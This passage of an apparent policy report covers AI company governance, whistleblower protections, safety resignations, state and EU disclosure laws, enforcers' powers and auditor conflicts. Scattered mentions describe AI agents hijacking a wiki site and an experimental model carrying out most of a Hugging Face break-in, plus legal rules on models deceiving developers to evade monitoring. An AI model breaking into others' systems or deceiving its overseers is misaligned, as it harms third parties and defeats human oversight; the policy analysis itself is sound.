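State officials have had similar trouble. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive and describes its work on the incidents as "extensive and transparent", according to Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But Nolan notes that OpenAI reportedly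 knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the public found out from independent researchers.

This makes employees' fear of speaking a safety problem in itself, though there is little evidence of this fear. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The three made much the same point in their open letter, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is really happening. All of these reports come from people in a dispute with OpenAI. But frightened employees seldom give their names, so better evidence would be hard to get even if the fear were widespread. An anonymous survey by one of the new outside assessors could help.

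According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that WilmerHale's review of Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew with the investigators. Employees who knew something damaging about Altman may have thought it too risky to say so.

### Whether resigning puts pressure on a company

Employees who can't change a company from inside can leave and say why. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, did this in May 2024. Axios reported that Altman agreed there was more to do, and that Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. But the company had already broken up Leike's team. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI were gone by August, and quoted Kokotajlo describing a "chilling effect" at the company.

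Departures by safety staff do not seem to be enough to make a company more careful. OpenAI lost some of its best-known safety researchers within a few months in 2024, and there is little sign that the departures made it handle its models more cautiously, despite heavy press coverage. They did help bring the company's exit agreements to light.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more visible consequences. Days earlier, he had read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. He warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, and the warning spread widely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Altman then endorsed "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up.

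Coxon deserves only part of the credit. Wang had coined the term "pacing", and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for it in July. The break-in had also alarmed people who had never heard of Coxon or Wang. Coxon's resignation probably turned an argument within the industry into a public one, at a moment when executives already had reason to look responsible. There had been no comparable accident when Leike resigned. Coxon was warning about the technology and the race to build it, so his influence is weak evidence of what would happen if someone resigned over an executive's investments.

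Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8, the day Korbak and his colleagues published their letter, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies.

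One argument for leaving is that these employees lend their employers credibility. A company with respected safety researchers can point to them when regulators or recruits ask whether it is careful. People who leave can also speak without worrying about their next promotion, and since 2024 OpenAI's former employees have been able to speak without losing vested units. If enough people with scarce skills left together, the company might have to change to keep the rest.

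The argument against resigning is that it removes the people most likely to object. A product team may find it easier to ship a model once the researcher who wanted another month of testing has left. Outsiders also lose someone who could tell them what is going wrong, since a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly when companies replace their best models every few months.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang show what critics can do from inside a company. One observer quoted by thezvi credited them with central roles in the pacing letter, the METR investigation and the effort to agree on a standard for monitoring across companies. Korbak could read OpenAI's records and argue with its managers about what METR should see. He can still criticise OpenAI, but he can no longer do either of those things. But their positions did not get METR more than six days, or protect them when the company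 stopped trusting them.

OpenAI's staff have forced the company to change course once, in 2023, when they threatened in a letter to leave unless Altman returned. Nearly all of them signed it, the board could meet their demand at once, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Few of these conditions hold when safety researchers resign one at a time. Even the pacing letter, which Wang guessed had signatures from 8% to 10% of employees at the leading companies, asked the US government to act and did not threaten a walkout. A smaller group could still have some power if its members were hard to replace and said what would make them stay before they left, since the threat is useful only until then.

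Whether an employee does more good by resigning publicly or by staying depends largely on whether anyone inside the company is listening. The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about its testing might have achieved more by resigning publicly than by accepting the answer that models had to ship on time. An employee who is helping an outside evaluator get access may do more good by staying. Embedded evaluators could eventually replace some of what the public loses when such employees leave, but Anthropic's agreement with METR does not allow Anthropic employees to discuss model architectures with the evaluators. Balesni and his colleagues feared that a change in architecture would make AI harder to monitor.

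## Disclosure laws and who can enforce them

Employees and critics took risks to reveal things that AI companies had kept private. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some safety information themselves, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. These rules mostly cover how a company manages the dangers of its models. They require companies to disclose very little about who makes the decisions and nothing about what those people own outside the company.

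### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

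The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows it, and how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A company could probably satisfy both requirements without saying who makes the final decision, whether the board can overrule that person, or which directors have a financial interest in the outcome.

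In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The public can't get these reports through the state's open-records law. From 2027, the office will produce an annual summary without company names, but it may have to be vague because the law covers so few companies.

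Many serious incidents fall outside SB 53's reporting rule. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone is killed or injured or the harm is catastrophic. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the law's bar for reporting as high. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the rule to losses of control, including the Hugging Face attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

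Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that narrowed some types of incident to those that caused actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of their in-house models confidential. The amendments also removed whistleblower protections for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the narrower eligibility.

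#### Protection for employees

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The permitted recipients do not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. These rules would not protect an employee who reported only that an executive had a stake in a supplier, although California's general whistleblower law might.

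The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for other violations of SB 53.

The law also deals with one conflict of interest directly. Large developers must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously, and must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. Like a recusal, this helps keep the accused out of the investigation, but it doesn't exclude the person's allies on the board. Quarterly reporting is also slow enough that a warning submitted in late May 2026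 could lawfully have reached OpenAI's directors after the July break-in.

### Penalties for breaking a promise

A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, or $1 million roughly every 15 minutes. A public finding that it had broken a safety promise would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

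California lets companies write their own rules because the technology changes quickly and the companies have much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. But a company that writes its own rules can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If it commits to a particular test before every release, skipping one may be a violation, but a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break.

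#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over an allegedly broken promise came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

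OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune, the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model rated "high" for hacking ability could also work autonomously for long periods. The disagreement was therefore partly about the meaning of a commitment OpenAI had written itself.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have brought a case over the release. His November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face break-in and, according to press reports, relied on other laws. The allegation has led to no public ruling on what counts as breaking a framework. It also did not involve a director's conflict of interest, so even a penalty would have been weak evidence that exposing such conflicts improves safety.

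#### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI released a separate Frontier Governance Framework on the same day the Illinois House passed its AI safety bill, SB 315. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI designed the framework to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. Critics say it promises less than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the three states were beginning to create "a de facto national framework", which would be an innocent reason to want one document that satisfies all three.

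The new document could also limit what California can penalise, depending on which framework counts under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, so the attorney general could argue that OpenAI must still follow it. OpenAI could respond that it only has to follow the document it published to comply with the law.

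If OpenAI won that argument, a clause like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might no longer be enforceable as part of its legal framework. The company still could not make materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. But that rule excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that changed its plans could say it meant the promise when it made it.

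SB 53 allows companies to weaken their safety frameworks. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then compare the versions and object, but the law gives the state no power to reject the new version for being weaker than the old one.

### How much frameworks reveal about boards

Companies' safety frameworks were vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties can't be the main cause of the vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

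The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight, internal audits and decision-making, was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The researchers found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over important steps such as pausing development.

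Companies could disclose much more about governance by copying what other companies already do. A company that matched the best score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion would get 75% for governance, compared with 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Any company can write down who is allowed to stop a release, while analysing the risks of a new kind of model may require science that doesn't exist yet.

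These scores measure what companies put in their frameworks, not what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. OpenAI's safety committee can delay models under the 2025 agreements with two attorneys general, even if a framework contains little about it. A company could also describe an impressive committee that never meets. Still, a framework that doesn't identify who made a release decision is of little use for finding out whether a director's outside interests affected it.

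### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and borrows much of its language from SB 53. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident and creates an oversight office that can write additional rules. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly outside audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says most of the Illinois rules begin in 2028, but companies must file ownership statements and avoid false safety claims starting in 2027.

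| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement of owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

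The ownership statements are the closest these state laws come to requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock market, the threshold rises to 50%. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day.

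OpenAI is still private, so it would have to name the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, whose stakes are already publicly known. Greg Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion at the time of the Musk trial, which is less than 5% if the company was then worth more than $600 billion. Anthropic listed its shares two months before the law takes effect, so it won't have to name Google or Amazon. Elon Musk owns just under half of SpaceX but casts about 82% of its votes, so he may cross the 50% line only if New York counts votes rather than shares.

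The statements also wouldn't reveal most of the conflicts that have become public, such as Sam Altman's one-third stake in Helion, because they list people who own part of the AI company, not the other companies that its executives own. New York must publish the names of the developers that file, but the law doesn't clearly require it to publish what they say about their owners.

#### The EU code of practice

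The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risks" can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, for example to a board committee. The code therefore requires more information about boards than SB 53 does, but mainly for regulators.

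In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, 3% would be about $1 billion, or about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The code calls for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is injured. That seems to fit the Hugging Face break-in better than SB 53's definition does. But the AI Act mainly governs models that companies offer in the EU, and OpenAI never planned to release the experimental model that did most of the hacking.

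Models used only inside a company are a weak point in both systems. California requires companies to summarize the catastrophic risks these models pose, usually every three months, and the EU code calls for them to describe how they use a model to develop others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what information companies should provide. It suggests disclosing how long models work without human direction, how the company has tested its safeguards and who has access. Regulators with that information in June 2026 might have asked OpenAI how it was monitoring its hacking tests.

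### What each enforcer can compel

Disclosure laws depend on someone being able to check what is disclosed. The main American enforcers have quite different powers, and only some have powers that cover safety decisions.

| Enforcer | What it can obtain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Documents, testimony, penalties and court-ordered changes | Must prove that the company broke a state law |
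| SEC | Accurate disclosure to investors, including insiders' deals | Does not decide whether a model is safe |
| FTC | Documents, testimony and orders against unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually can't fine a company for a first offence |
| Shareholders of a Delaware PBC | Board records and a court's review of directors' decisions | Directors have wide latitude |

#### Attorneys general

State attorneys general have the most power over how AI companies handle safety. They can demand internal records and ask a judge to change how a company operates, as Bonta has done over the break-in. The 2025 agreements give California and Delaware extra influence over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but neither state has an equivalent agreement with Anthropic or xAI.

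Federal politics could weaken state laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. OpenAI had raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security. This requirement would address the failure at Hugging Face, and it would also place a burden on OpenAI's competitors that OpenAI had already accepted.

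#### The SEC and the FTC

The SEC can obtain the information that state AI laws leave out. Companies that file reports with it must describe their larger deals with insiders, which is why the attorneys general who complained about Altman's investments turned to the SEC. The agency can delay a listing if the prospectus is inadequate, and it can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from running a listed company. It has less control over companies that stay private, although the ban on fraud also applies to private share sales.

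Investors care about dangerous models when an accident could cost them money. A prospectus that concealed a serious safety problem might therefore break securities law. But the SEC usually lets a company take a risk that it has described accurately. For example, a company could disclose that a director profits from faster releases and still leave that director in charge of them.

The FTC's consumer protection power, which is separate from its power over shared directors, lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use may be deceiving its customers. Published safety frameworks could make such a case easier by putting the company's claims in writing. The FTC usually obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates it.

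In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC could learn from the subpoenas how people at the companies made particular safety decisions, but it keeps most of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

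#### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit and the public benefit if they hold at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed and worth more than $100 million, they need only $2 million worth of shares.

In June 2026 Anthropic was private and valued at $965 billion, so shareholders would have needed about $19.3 billion of stock to sue. Google, Amazon and perhaps some individual founders had that much, but few people with an interest in challenging management did. Shareholders now need only $2 million of stock, about 0.00013% of the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, so forty investors with $50,000 each could bring a case together.

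Anthropic's listing therefore gave many more people the power to sue than SB 53 did. But they would still have to overcome the wide latitude Delaware law gives directors, and evidence of a director's conflict of interest could help them do that.

Such a suit could also reduce safety. Directors must consider shareholders' financial interests along with the public benefit, so an investor who lost money when Anthropic delayed a model could accuse them of neglecting profit. The directors would probably win if they had considered the matter properly, but the threat of a suit might make a board more reluctant to delay a model.

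Shareholders may get more from Delaware's inspection law, which sets no minimum shareholding. If they have a proper purpose, they can ask for board minutes, materials given to directors, and the questionnaires directors fill out about their independence. These could show whether anyone raised a conflict before a vote. They would show much less about decisions that never reached the board, such as OpenAI's decision to keep its hacking tests running.

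### Auditors with conflicts of their own

An outside auditor could examine those lower-level decisions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors access to confidential records and staff interviews, and letting them assess how the whole company makes safety decisions. They argue that publishing more information can't replace such audits, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and hard for outsiders to interpret.

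AI companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. This is a structural conflict of interest, because an auditor that delivers bad news may not be hired again. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. As in the experiments with advisers and jars of coins, disclosing the conflict might do little to improve the advice if the auditor still needs the work.

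The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, addresses the most obvious financial ties between AI developers and their auditors. It bars them from having a financial interest in each other, and developers can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit, and the developer must publish the report, with some redactions, within 30 days. But the developer still hires the auditor each year, so an auditor could lose next year's contract over an unfavorable report.

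California took a broader approach to independence but did not make audits compulsory. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. Auditors who check compliance with state law may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest likely to impair their objectivity. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. Companies that volunteer for an audit can cite it if they are sued over harm from a model, though it won't decide the case.

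The difference would matter for Gray Swan, the testing company co-founded by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. If neither company owned part of the other, the Illinois ban, as worded, might not stop Gray Swan from auditing OpenAI, although Gray Swan would have to report any conflicts among its staff. California's rule covers business interests more generally and would be much more likely to bar the audit.

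A panel advising Newsom proposed in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would address auditors' fear of losing a client, though they might then worry about pleasing state officials instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors, requiring them to disclose financial relationships, and setting a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, to audit the auditors.

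Strict waiting periods would keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of auditing for a while, in a field that already has few experts, but weak rules would let an auditor examine a company while hoping to work there. Dean Ball, a co-author of the auditing proposal, has since joined OpenAI. He also advised the project behind *Trust but Verify*, and one of that report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic. Singer and colleagues disclose both moves and state that the two men did the work before changing jobs.
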